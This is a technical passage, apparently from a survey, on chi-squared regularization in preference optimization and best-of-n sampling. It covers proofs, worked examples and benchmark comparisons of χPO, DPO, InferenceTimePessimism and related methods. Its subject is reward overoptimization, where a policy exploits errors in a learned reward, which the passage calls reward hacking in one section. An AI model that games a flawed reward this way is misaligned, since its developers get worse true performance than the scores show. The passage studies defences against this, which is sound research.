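The extra $z$ changes which policies can be optimal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Some response must have a ratio of at most 1, and no other response's reward can exceed that response's reward by more than 1. So no ratio can exceed $1 + 1/\beta$ under the mixed penalty, while the limit under KL alone is $e^{1/\beta}$.

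| $\beta$ | Largest ratio, chi-squared plus KL | Largest ratio, KL only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 490 million |
| 0.01 | 101 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ |

The first limit is strict for long text. A ratio of 21 over 200 tokens makes each token of a favoured response about 1.5% more likely on average, compared with 10.5% under KL with the same $\beta$.

### The guarantee and its proof

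The theorem concerns $n$ comparisons between pairs of base-model responses, with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the developer searches a finite class $\Pi$ of policies, which must contain the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. It also assumes that no policy in the class implies a reward difference larger than some $V_{\max}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret against every comparator at once is then at most of order

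$$V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta\,C + \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a given comparator, the best choice of $\beta$ makes the other two terms about as large as the first. The regret then falls like $\sqrt{C\log|\Pi|/n}$, which is a single-policy guarantee. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also show that no such guarantee is possible for preferences that do not come from a reward.

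The exponential factors come from the Bradley–Terry model. If $R_{\max}$ rises from 1 to 5, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of $e^{16}$, or about 9 million, before accounting for $V_{\max}$. Even with $R_{\max} = 1$ and $V_{\max} = 2$, the constants in the proof require more than $10^8\,C\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ comparisons to guarantee a regret of 0.1. The theorem is therefore much more useful for understanding how regret scales than for deciding how much data to collect.

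The proof treats χPO as if it had trained a reward model. Define the implicit reward of the output as $\hat r = \beta\,\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Because χPO maximizes the likelihood of the labels, the differences in $\hat r$ between base-model responses are accurate, with a root mean squared error $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. Because the penalty is convex, $\hat\pi$ is also exactly the policy that maximizes $\hat r$ minus the mixed penalty. It therefore scores at least as well on this objective as the comparator does, and the regret splits into two parts:

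- The objective may undervalue the comparator. The reward error contributes at most $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ and the penalty at most a constant times $\beta C$. This part is the bias, and it grows with $\beta$.
- The objective may overvalue the output, whose coefficient is $\hat C$. The reward error contributes up to $\sqrt{\hat C}\,\varepsilon$, but the penalty subtracts $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\hat C$. Whatever $\hat C$ is, the difference never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. This part is the overoptimization error, and it shrinks as $\beta$ grows.

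The assumption about $V_{\max}$ limits every density ratio in the class to roughly $V_{\max}/\beta$, and so amounts to coverage of every policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that this does not assume the result, because the best policy under their penalty obeys such a limit anyway and discarding the others loses nothing. DPO has no comparable option, because its own target policy can have ratios as large as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Using only the limit $\hat C \le V_{\max}/\beta$ would leave an overoptimization error of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt\beta$ and a bias of $\beta C$, so the best $\beta$ would give regret of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Best-of-n has the same rate and also caps the ratio, with $N$ in place of $1/\beta$. The improvement to $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ comes from subtracting the penalty in the second part.

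The best $\beta$ is proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, but nobody knows $C$ for a good comparator. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon$ is safe, but the regret then grows like $C$ rather than $\sqrt C$. Under the earlier bound for an explicit reward model, the regret against a comparator with $C = 100$ would be up to about $60\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ instead of $20\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. When a class of reward models defines the policies, some value of $\beta$ achieves the better rate for all comparators at once, but that value depends on the true rewards, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues know of no way to find it from data.

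A version with an explicit reward model achieves a similar rate without $V_{\max}$. It replaces the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the penalty with $\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta\pi)$ for a small $\eta$, which is at most $1/\eta$ for any response. It also needs a sample of prompts for the policy search, but these require no labels and are cheap to collect.

### Four responses and two reward models

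The two penalties behave differently in a small example with one prompt and four possible responses. The developer has $n$ labelled comparisons and two candidate reward models.

| Response | Base-model probability | True reward (model 1) | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| Rare A | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Rare B | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary | $(n-2)/(2n)$ | 0 | 0 |

For large $n$, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The two models then fit the labels equally well, and the developer may end up with model 2. The data are too limited to compete with a policy that always answers Rare A, because its coefficient is $2n$. But there is enough data to match the policy that always gives the safe response, which has $C = 2$.

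χPO does so with $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$. It favours Rare B, as model 2 recommends, but the ratio cannot exceed $1 + \sqrt n$, so the response's probability stays below about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. With 10,000 comparisons and $\beta = 0.01$, Rare B becomes 49 times likelier than under the base model and still has a probability of only 0.24%. The regret is 0.0012.

DPO fits the same reward model, but its policy gives Rare B $e^{1/(2\beta)}/n$ times the probability of the safe response. For $\beta \le 1/(2\log n)$ this factor is at least 1, and the regret is about ¼ or more. With $\beta = 0.01$, the policy returns Rare B almost every time and the regret is ½. RLHF with a KL penalty would return the same policy, since it has the same reward model and maximizer.

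DPO fails on this single prompt when $\beta$ is small, but a larger $\beta$ fixes the problem. At $\beta = 1/\log n$, its regret is only about $1/\sqrt n$. In an appendix, Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore add a second, equally common prompt on which a large $\beta$ fails. There the safe response has a small true reward of $\zeta = \log 2/(2\log n)$, the other three responses have zero reward, and both models agree. If $\beta \ge 1/(2\log n)$, DPO can at most double the odds of the safe response, so it gives that response no more than two thirds of the time. Its regret averaged over both prompts is then at least $\zeta/6$, or about $0.058/\log n$.

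The next table gives the regret on the two-prompt problem when the developer has ended up with model 2.

| Comparisons | χPO with $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ | DPO with its best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006 | 0.0057 |

Since DPO's regret falls only as $1/\log n$, getting it below 0.001 would take more than $10^{25}$ comparisons. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO, which several groups had proposed as a form of pessimism, does not help here because the two candidate policies give base-model responses the same average log-probability, so the extra loss is the same for both. The guarantees for that method require a convex class of reward models, which neural networks do not form.

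The example also reproduces practitioners' observation that DPO can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. With a small $\beta$, DPO moves probability from the responses in the data to one that no annotator has seen. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that gradient-based training would not change the parameters of a response that never appears in the data. This is true if each response has its own parameter, but responses in a neural network share parameters, so training on some of them changes the rewards of others, though seldom as harmfully as in this example.

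### Tests on language models

Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), using about 93,000 labelled pairs. The base model was Pythia-1B after supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries of 512 posts against reference summaries, and each result is the average of three training runs.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate | Penalty in χPO |
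|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% | weaker |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% | chi-squared |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% | weaker |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% | weaker |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% | weaker |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% | weaker |

The last column matters because only one of the six rows tests the chi-squared penalty itself. The density ratio of a whole response can be large enough to make training unstable, so in the other five settings the researchers replaced $z$ in the link function with its fourth root. This gives a penalty between KL and chi-squared, with a somewhat slower guaranteed rate. They chose the exponent and the weight of the KL term by a small grid search, and DPO has neither parameter to tune.

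The results are stronger evidence for χPO's robustness than for higher peak performance. The best χPO model beats the best DPO model by 0.7 points, which is within the standard error. With longer training or a smaller $\beta$, DPO collapses while χPO mostly maintains its performance, although it too drops, to 48%, after four epochs. Part of the gap arises because the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, whose policies stayed much closer to the base model in KL.

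An independent comparison came out mixed. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with several methods, including their own, which reweights DPO's loss by density ratios. On TL;DR with $\beta = 0.01$, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimization. On ordinary chat tasks with $\beta = 0.05$, it had no consistent advantage over DPO:

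| Benchmark | χPO | DPO | Reweighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 win rate | 67.2% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 win rate | 6.85% | 5.81% | 6.33% |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 score | 5.09 | 5.39 | 5.44 |

One would expect this pattern from a strict penalty, which helps most when the model would overoptimize severely without it and can limit the model's improvement in other cases.

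### Preference data from other models

The theorem requires the compared responses to come from the base model. Developers often use public datasets of responses from other models, in which case the density ratio to the base model no longer measures how well the data cover a response.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that χPO can fail in this setting. They construct a problem with three responses in which more than half of the data concern the best one. A poor response appears only once and wins its comparison by luck. For every dataset size and every $\beta$ up to ⅓, χPO then has regret above 0.15 with probability at least about 10%. DPO fails in the same way. In a second construction, the initial model is already the best in its class, but the data rarely include its good responses, and an unlucky label makes χPO worsen the model. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because the data do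 not come from the initial model. Rashidinejad and Tian point this out for the first construction.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect in a simulation with three actions. The data distribution gives the best action a probability of 0.93. χPO beats DPO when the base model has the same distribution, but fails when the base model gives the best action a probability of only 0.00025, because it then treats an action that is common in the data as uncertain. Rewards average 1.5 for the best action and 1 for the others, and $\beta = 0.001$. Even with the exact averages, χPO could raise the best action's probability to at most about 500 times the base model's, so it would choose that action only about 12% of the time.

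Their own method, PEPO, obtains its pessimism elsewhere. It splits the comparisons into disjoint subsets, trains a DPO-style model on each, and favours responses to which all the models give a high probability. They compared the methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4. These are the win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, each at the method's best epoch:

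| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χPO still worked reasonably well outside the conditions of its theorem, but it was not the best choice there. PEPO's guarantee has the $\sqrt C$ rate, with coverage measured under the data distribution, and requires no knowledge of that distribution or of $C$. However, the guarantee applies only to finite tables of prompts and responses, and its bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for text. The χPO bound depends instead on the logarithm of the size of the policy class and can apply to neural networks. Barla and colleagues list finding a method with both advantages as an open problem.

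### A penalty derived from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a chi-squared penalty without modelling preference data. They call a reward function a proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

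Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base-policy averages, and write $g$ for the improvement of a policy in the true reward and $\hat g$ for its improvement in the proxy. Their theorem states that

$$g \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\Big(\hat g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The standardized proxy equals $\rho$ times the standardized true reward plus a remainder with mean zero and variance $1-\rho^2$ under the base policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, moving to a policy with divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. With $\rho = 0.8$, a proxy gain guarantees a higher true reward only if it exceeds 0.6 standard deviations at $\chi^2 = 1$, or 6 at $\chi^2 = 100$.

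Correlation ignores scale, so a proxy equal to half the true reward has $\rho = 1$ and needs no penalty. This answers one objection to squared error. A developer still has to know $\rho$ or a lower limit on it to use the bound as a certificate.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty with online reinforcement learning. In their language-model task, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, each at its best strength. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16. Using a penalty mattered far more than which one was used, and the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs. They also trained agents in four multi-step simulated environments, where they penalized differences in how often policies visit each state or state–action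 pair. The best chi-squared version had a higher true reward than the best KL version in traffic control, blood-glucose management and a small grid world, but a lower one in pandemic management.

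## Chi-squared regularization by rejection sampling at inference

The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm of Huang, Block and colleagues applies the chi-squared penalty without training a new policy. It draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability that depends on its learned reward. Unlike best-of-n, it has separate settings for how many responses to draw and how far to move from the base model, which lets it reach the best possible worst-case rate of $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. In experiments, it prevented the drop in performance that very large batches cause with weak reward models, but best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ often does about as well.

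### The algorithm

The target is the policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$. As in preference optimization, its density ratio is

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right).$$

The threshold $\lambda$ has to make the ratios average 1 over the base model's responses. Computing it exactly would require the reward of every possible response, so the algorithm estimates it:

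1. Draw $N$ responses, score them, and find the threshold $\hat\lambda$ at which their $N$ ratios average exactly 1.
2. Set $M = (R_{\max}-\hat\lambda)/\beta$, the largest ratio that any response could have. Draw up to $N$ fresh responses, accept each with probability $w(y)/M$, and return the first one accepted.
3. If all $N$ fail, return one more draw from the base model.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\beta = 0.1$, and five draws have learned rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If $k$ responses with total reward $S$ lie above the threshold $\hat\lambda$, their ratios must add to 5, so $\hat\lambda = (S - 0.5)/k$. The algorithm starts with all five and repeatedly drops the lowest reward, recomputing $\hat\lambda$ each time, until every remaining reward is above the threshold.

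| Rewards kept | Threshold | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.42 | drop 0.1 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.50 | drop 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.57 | drop 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 0.60 | stop |

The top two responses have ratios of 2 and 3, and $M$ is 4. In the second stage, the algorithm always rejects a fresh response with a reward of 0.5, accepts one with a reward of 0.8 half of the time, and accepts one with a reward of 0.9 three quarters of the time. If the fresh draws resemble the first five, each has a one in four chance of acceptance. The chance that every draw is rejected is then 24% for five draws and 0.3% for twenty.

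Best-of-n would always return the response with reward 0.9. The chi-squared target gives that response a probability of 60% and the runner-up 40%. If the two had scored 0.90 and 0.89, the split would have been almost even. Unlike best-of-n, the rule depends on the size of the lead. A smaller $\beta$ makes the rule greedier, and at $\beta = 0.02$ only the top response of these five remains above the threshold.

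### Regret and the number of draws

The main guarantee, Theorem 4.1, requires $N$ to be at least of order $R_{\max}/\beta$, times a logarithm. The regret against any comparator is then at most of order

$$\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} + \beta\,C + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{\beta}.$$

Up to constants, this bound matches the earlier one for the exact policy that maximizes the penalized objective. Estimating the threshold does little harm because an error in it has the same effect as a slightly different penalty. If the ratios at $\hat\lambda$ average $a$ instead of 1 over the base model, rescaling them gives exactly the optimal policy for a penalty of $a\beta$. The proof shows that $a$ is very likely to lie between ½ and 3/2, given enough draws.

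For a fixed $\beta$, the bound does not get worse as $N$ grows. In the earlier example, half of the base model's responses are perfect, one overrated response has probability 1 in 5,000, and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$. Best-of-n has a regret of 0.2 with 2,500 draws and 0.5 with a million. With $\beta = 0.007$, the chi-squared target gives the overrated response only 3.4 times its base-model probability, or 0.07%, and the regret is about 0.0003 however many draws are available. The second stage usually needs only three or four draws.

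Accuracy can still fall as $N$ rises. Huang, Block and colleagues note that the algorithm may do better than its guarantee at small $N$ and then decline, but it cannot drop below the guaranteed level.

With $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt C$, as before, the regret is of order $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, and the number of draws is about $\sqrt C/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, up to factors of the reward range and logarithms. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, this means about 320 draws and a regret of roughly 0.03. The chi-squared bound for best-of-n leads to a similar number of draws, 280, but bounds the regret only by 0.17.

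With the constants in the proof, however, rejection sampling has a guaranteed regret of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for best-of-n, but needs more than 200,000 draws, compared with 770. Nearly all of its draws are used to estimate the threshold.

Every algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ draws, by the lower bound. That bound concerns comparators whose $C$ is nearly constant, so it does not settle whether the extra factor of $\sqrt C$ is necessary.

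The best $\beta$ differs between prompts, and a value that suits one can be far too cautious for another. Suppose that the reward model is a perfect checker, which gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and let $p$ be the base model's pass rate. If $\beta \le p$, the target policy is always right. If $\beta > p$, the threshold is negative, wrong answers keep some probability, and the policy is right with probability

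$$\frac{p\,(1+\beta-p)}{\beta}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the sampler is right only 11% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't help. Best-of-n with 500 draws would be right 99% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem. The comparator that is always right has $C = 100$ and the reward error is zero, so $\beta$ should be as small as possible. But a developer who uses one $\beta$ for a whole benchmark cannot adjust it for each prompt.

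### Why simulating a KL penalty can take far more draws

The same procedure can sample from the KL-regularized policy, whose density ratio is $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Rejection sampling accepts about one draw in $M$, so the number of draws needed per accepted sample is proportional to the largest ratio.

The limits on the ratio from chi-squared preference optimization also apply here. The ratio is at most $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ with a chi-squared penalty, but can be as large as about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ with a KL penalty. With chi-squared, the number of draws therefore grows at most linearly in $1/\beta$, up to logarithmic factors. In the example with $C = 10$, where $\beta$ is 0.0032, the limits are about 317 for chi-squared and $10^{137}$ for KL.

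Even a better sampling scheme can need exponentially many draws in $1/\beta$ to approximate the KL-regularized policy. Suppose one response has base-model probability $e^{-1/\beta}$ and a learned reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. The KL-regularized policy returns the rare response half the time. Any rule that picks from $N$ base-model draws returns it with probability at most $Ne^{-1/\beta}$, so returning it even a quarter of the time takes at least $e^{1/\beta}/4$ draws. That is about 5,500 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 120 million for $\beta = 0.05$. The chi-squared policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the same response a probability of only 0.05%, so a single base-model draw closely approximates that policy.

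This is a worst case for KL. If learned rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest density ratio is about $1/\beta$ under KL and $\sqrt{2/\beta}$ under chi-squared, or 100 and 14 for $\beta = 0.01$. Chi-squared needs fewer samples partly because its policy stays closer to the base model at the same $\beta$, which makes it easier to simulate.

### Experiments on math and multiple-choice questions

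Huang, Block and colleagues compared the algorithm with best-of-n on three benchmarks: GSM8K, college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and 512 problems from the harder competition set MATH. They generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and repeatedly drew subsets of $N = 2^{13} = 8{,}192$. Unlike the version in the theory, their implementation uses the same samples to estimate the threshold and to choose a response, and if it rejects all of them, it returns the best-of-n choice instead of a base-model draw.

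The next table gives results for Phi-3-Mini. Each entry is the change in accuracy relative to the base model's accuracy, with the chi-squared method first and best-of-n second.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.87% / −5.61% | −0.71% / −5.61% | +3.41% / +3.32% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.61% / +4.10% | +14.29% / +7.57% | +18.36% / +15.36% |
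| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.03% / +12.12% | +24.48% / +25.41% | +41.47% / +41.74% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +12.44% / +13.12% | +21.12% / +16.20% | +26.72% / +21.72% |

The standard errors are about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU, so many of the differences are not statistically significant. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, where best-of-n reduced accuracy and the chi-squared method did not.

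The same pattern appears across the other base models, Phi-3-Small, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-3B. With the two smaller reward models, the chi-squared method had the higher average in 20 of 22 comparisons, with one tie. With the two larger ones, best-of-n had the higher average in 14 of 22. So the penalty helps most when the reward model is poor, as expected.

The comparison favours the chi-squared method, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but kept $N$ fixed for best-of-n. Even so, best-of-n did clearly better in one case: with Mistral-7B on GSM8K and ARMO-RM as the reward model, it raised accuracy by 63.7%, against 53.2% for the chi-squared method. A small enough $\beta$ turns the chi-squared method into best-of-n, so a wider search over $\beta$ should have closed this gap.

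Sriraman and Block object, on practical grounds, that best-of-n with an optimal $N$ mostly outperformed the chi-squared method in these experiments, in either accuracy or compute. Block also co-wrote the original paper, which describes the two methods as similar once $N$ is well tuned and attributes this to the right-or-wrong grading.

The objection holds for the losses in the table, because best-of-$N$ with one draw is the base model, so tuning $N$ can always bring its change in accuracy up to at least zero. On GSM8K with OASST, the chi-squared method's gain of 0.87% is within one standard error of zero.

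The experiments support the narrower claim that adding computation is less risky with the chi-squared method. On Mistral-7B, it overoptimized less than best-of-n over a range of $\beta$, although avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required tuning $\beta$. At small $\beta$, accuracy dipped slightly as $N$ grew, which Huang, Block and colleagues trace to the best-of-n fallback. A developer still needs some graded examples to choose $\beta$, just as they would to choose $N$ for best-of-n, but can then increase $N$ without tuning $\beta$ again.

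Open-ended tasks would be a better test of the theory. The paper's only experiment on such tasks used 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five repetitions instead of fifty. The results were too noisy to distinguish the two methods.

### Adapting the penalty to the prompt

Hsu and colleagues argue that no fixed degree of caution suits every prompt, and that the distribution of learned rewards indicates how much is needed. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the share of base-model responses within $u$ of the maximum is about $u^{1/\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 0.2$, only one response in 100,000 scores above 0.9, while with $\kappa = 5$, 63% do. They call the tail light when $\kappa$ is small and heavy when it is large, an unusual usage in which "heavy" means that high scores are common.

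In these terms, their analysis favours the aggressive weighting of a KL penalty for light tails and a chi-squared penalty for heavy ones.

Their method, Best-of-Tails, moves between the two with the Tsallis divergence of order $\alpha$,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha} - 1\Big),$$

which tends to KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and equals $\chi^2$ at $\alpha = 2$. For each prompt, the method estimates $\kappa$ from the $K \approx \sqrt N$ highest rewards $r_{(1)} \ge r_{(2)} \ge \dots$ with the Hill estimator, a standard tool of extreme-value statistics:

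$$\hat\kappa = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}.$$

It then sets $\alpha = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa+\kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate over all prompts, so a prompt with the median estimate gets $\alpha = 1.5$. Finally, it picks one of the $N$ draws at random with weights $\big(1+(\alpha-1)\hat r/\beta\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 draws on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions. Best-of-n often overoptimized at large $N$, and their chi-squared baseline stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat both in some settings, such as Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on MATH, and roughly matched the better of the two in others. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of $\kappa$ is noisy below about 50 draws and that the formula for $\alpha$ is a heuristic.

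However, the chi-squared rule in their formulas differs from InferenceTimePessimism because it has no threshold to remove low-scoring responses. It weights responses by $1 + \hat r/\beta$, or simply by $\hat r$. On the five rewards from before, this gives the top response at most 35% of the probability, however small $\beta$ is, whereas the rule with a threshold can give it 100%. If learned rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, weighting without a threshold can raise their average to at most 0.67, compared with 0.95 for the rule with a threshold and $\beta = 0.01$.

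If the experiments follow these formulas, the baseline's early plateau comes partly from the missing threshold. The theoretical case for chi-squared under heavy tails has the same weakness, because it relies on distortion staying bounded as $\beta$ goes to zero, and with a threshold the distortion can grow without limit. The idea of adjusting caution to each prompt remains plausible, but these results don't show how much it improves on InferenceTimePessimism.

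Another way to be less cautious overall is to penalize only the responses whose rewards look unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider chi-squared regularization too conservative in practice because it restrains all unusual responses, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary base-model responses. The network's error tends to be large on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of it from the learned reward and then apply best-of-n. This method goes beyond sample-and-evaluate access because it uses the reward model's internal features, so the worst-case limit of $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ need not apply.

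They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B as the base model and OASST as the reward model, training the small network only on GSM8K questions. The accuracies with 512 draws were:

| Choose the response by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Learned reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

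The penalty prevented most of the damage on GSM8K, but on the other two benchmarks, ignoring the learned reward worked better than combining it with the penalty. OASST seems to have been a poor guide there, and much of the gain came from preferring typical responses. Experiments with a stronger reward model would better test whether penalizing individual responses preserves useful high scores that a chi-squared penalty gives up.

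## Coverage when the objective itself contains a divergence penalty

The guarantees so far judge a policy by its true reward, and any penalty is only a means to that end. Another line of work makes the penalized reward the goal. A policy then scores

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \beta\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D$ is some divergence. The comparator $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest score, and the gap $J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)$ takes the place of regret. If $\beta$ stays fixed, this gap can shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The coverage this takes depends on the divergence. A chi-squared penalty needs none, while the usual KL penalty needs a limit on the largest density ratio. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

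### Curvature

Suppose the base model gives two responses equal probability and the learned reward has an error of $e$ in the difference between them. Without a penalty, the learner may pick the worse response and lose up to $e$. With a KL penalty, the best policy splits its probability between the two, and the error only shifts the split. The penalized score is flat at its maximum, so a small shift lowers it only slightly, by at most $e^2/(8\beta)$. For $\beta = 0.1$, reducing $e$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces this limit from 0.0125 to 0.000125. Since statistical errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ samples, the limit shrinks like $1/n$.

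For an f-divergence, the score is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,r^* - \beta f(w)]$. A small reward error $\Delta(y)$ moves the best ratio by about $\Delta/(\beta f''(w))$, and the gap is then at most about

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\Delta^2}{f''(w)}\right].$$

The second derivative $f''$ therefore determines how much coverage matters. Reverse KL is the RLHF penalty, and forward KL swaps the two policies.

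| Penalty | $f''(w)$ | Weight on $\Delta^2$ | Largest ratio of the best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, $\tfrac12\chi^2$ | $1$ | $1$ | 11 |
| Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $1/w$ | $w$ | 22,000 |
| Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | $1/w^2$ | $w^2$ | no limit |

With a weight of 1, the average is $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$, which the training data control directly. The other weights magnify errors on responses that the base model rarely gives.

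### Chi-squared penalties need no coverage condition

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies any f-divergence penalty with $f'' \ge \alpha > 0$. The learner sees base-model responses with noisy rewards, fits a reward function by least squares and maximizes the penalized learned reward, without pessimism. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal penalized reward, it needs about $\log\mathcal N/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)$ samples, where $\log\mathcal N$ is the log size of the class of candidate reward functions. This bound contains no density ratio, and a lower bound of the same order shows that the rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

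The chi-squared case, with $\alpha = 1$, has a short proof. Let $w^*$ and $\hat w$ be the density ratios of the comparator and the output, and let $d$ be the root mean square of $w^* - \hat w$ under the base model. The penalized learned reward is quadratic in $w$ and $\hat w$ maximizes it, so $w^*$ scores at least $\beta d^2/2$ lower on it. Replacing the learned reward by the true one changes the difference between the two scores by $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(r^*-\hat r)(w^*-\hat w)]$, which is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\,d$ by Cauchy–Schwarz. Hence

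$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\,d - \frac{\beta}{2}\,d^2 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

Coverage drops out at the last step because, even if the two policies are far apart, the penalty subtracts more than the reward error can add once $d$ exceeds $2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\beta$.

The guarantee is this strong partly because its target is modest. On a right-or-wrong prompt where the base model's pass rate is 0.001 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the chi-squared penalty is right 1.1% of the time, while the best policy under reverse KL is right 96% of the time. The chi-squared policy is easy to learn from base-model data because it is close to the base model.

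The result also assumes that the data came from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ used in the penalty. If they came from another model $\mu$, the same proof would need a bound on the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$ to convert a bound on the reward error under $\mu$ into one under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### Reverse KL needs the largest ratio

For reverse KL, Zhao and colleagues start from an inequality that holds for errors of any size:

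$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2].$$

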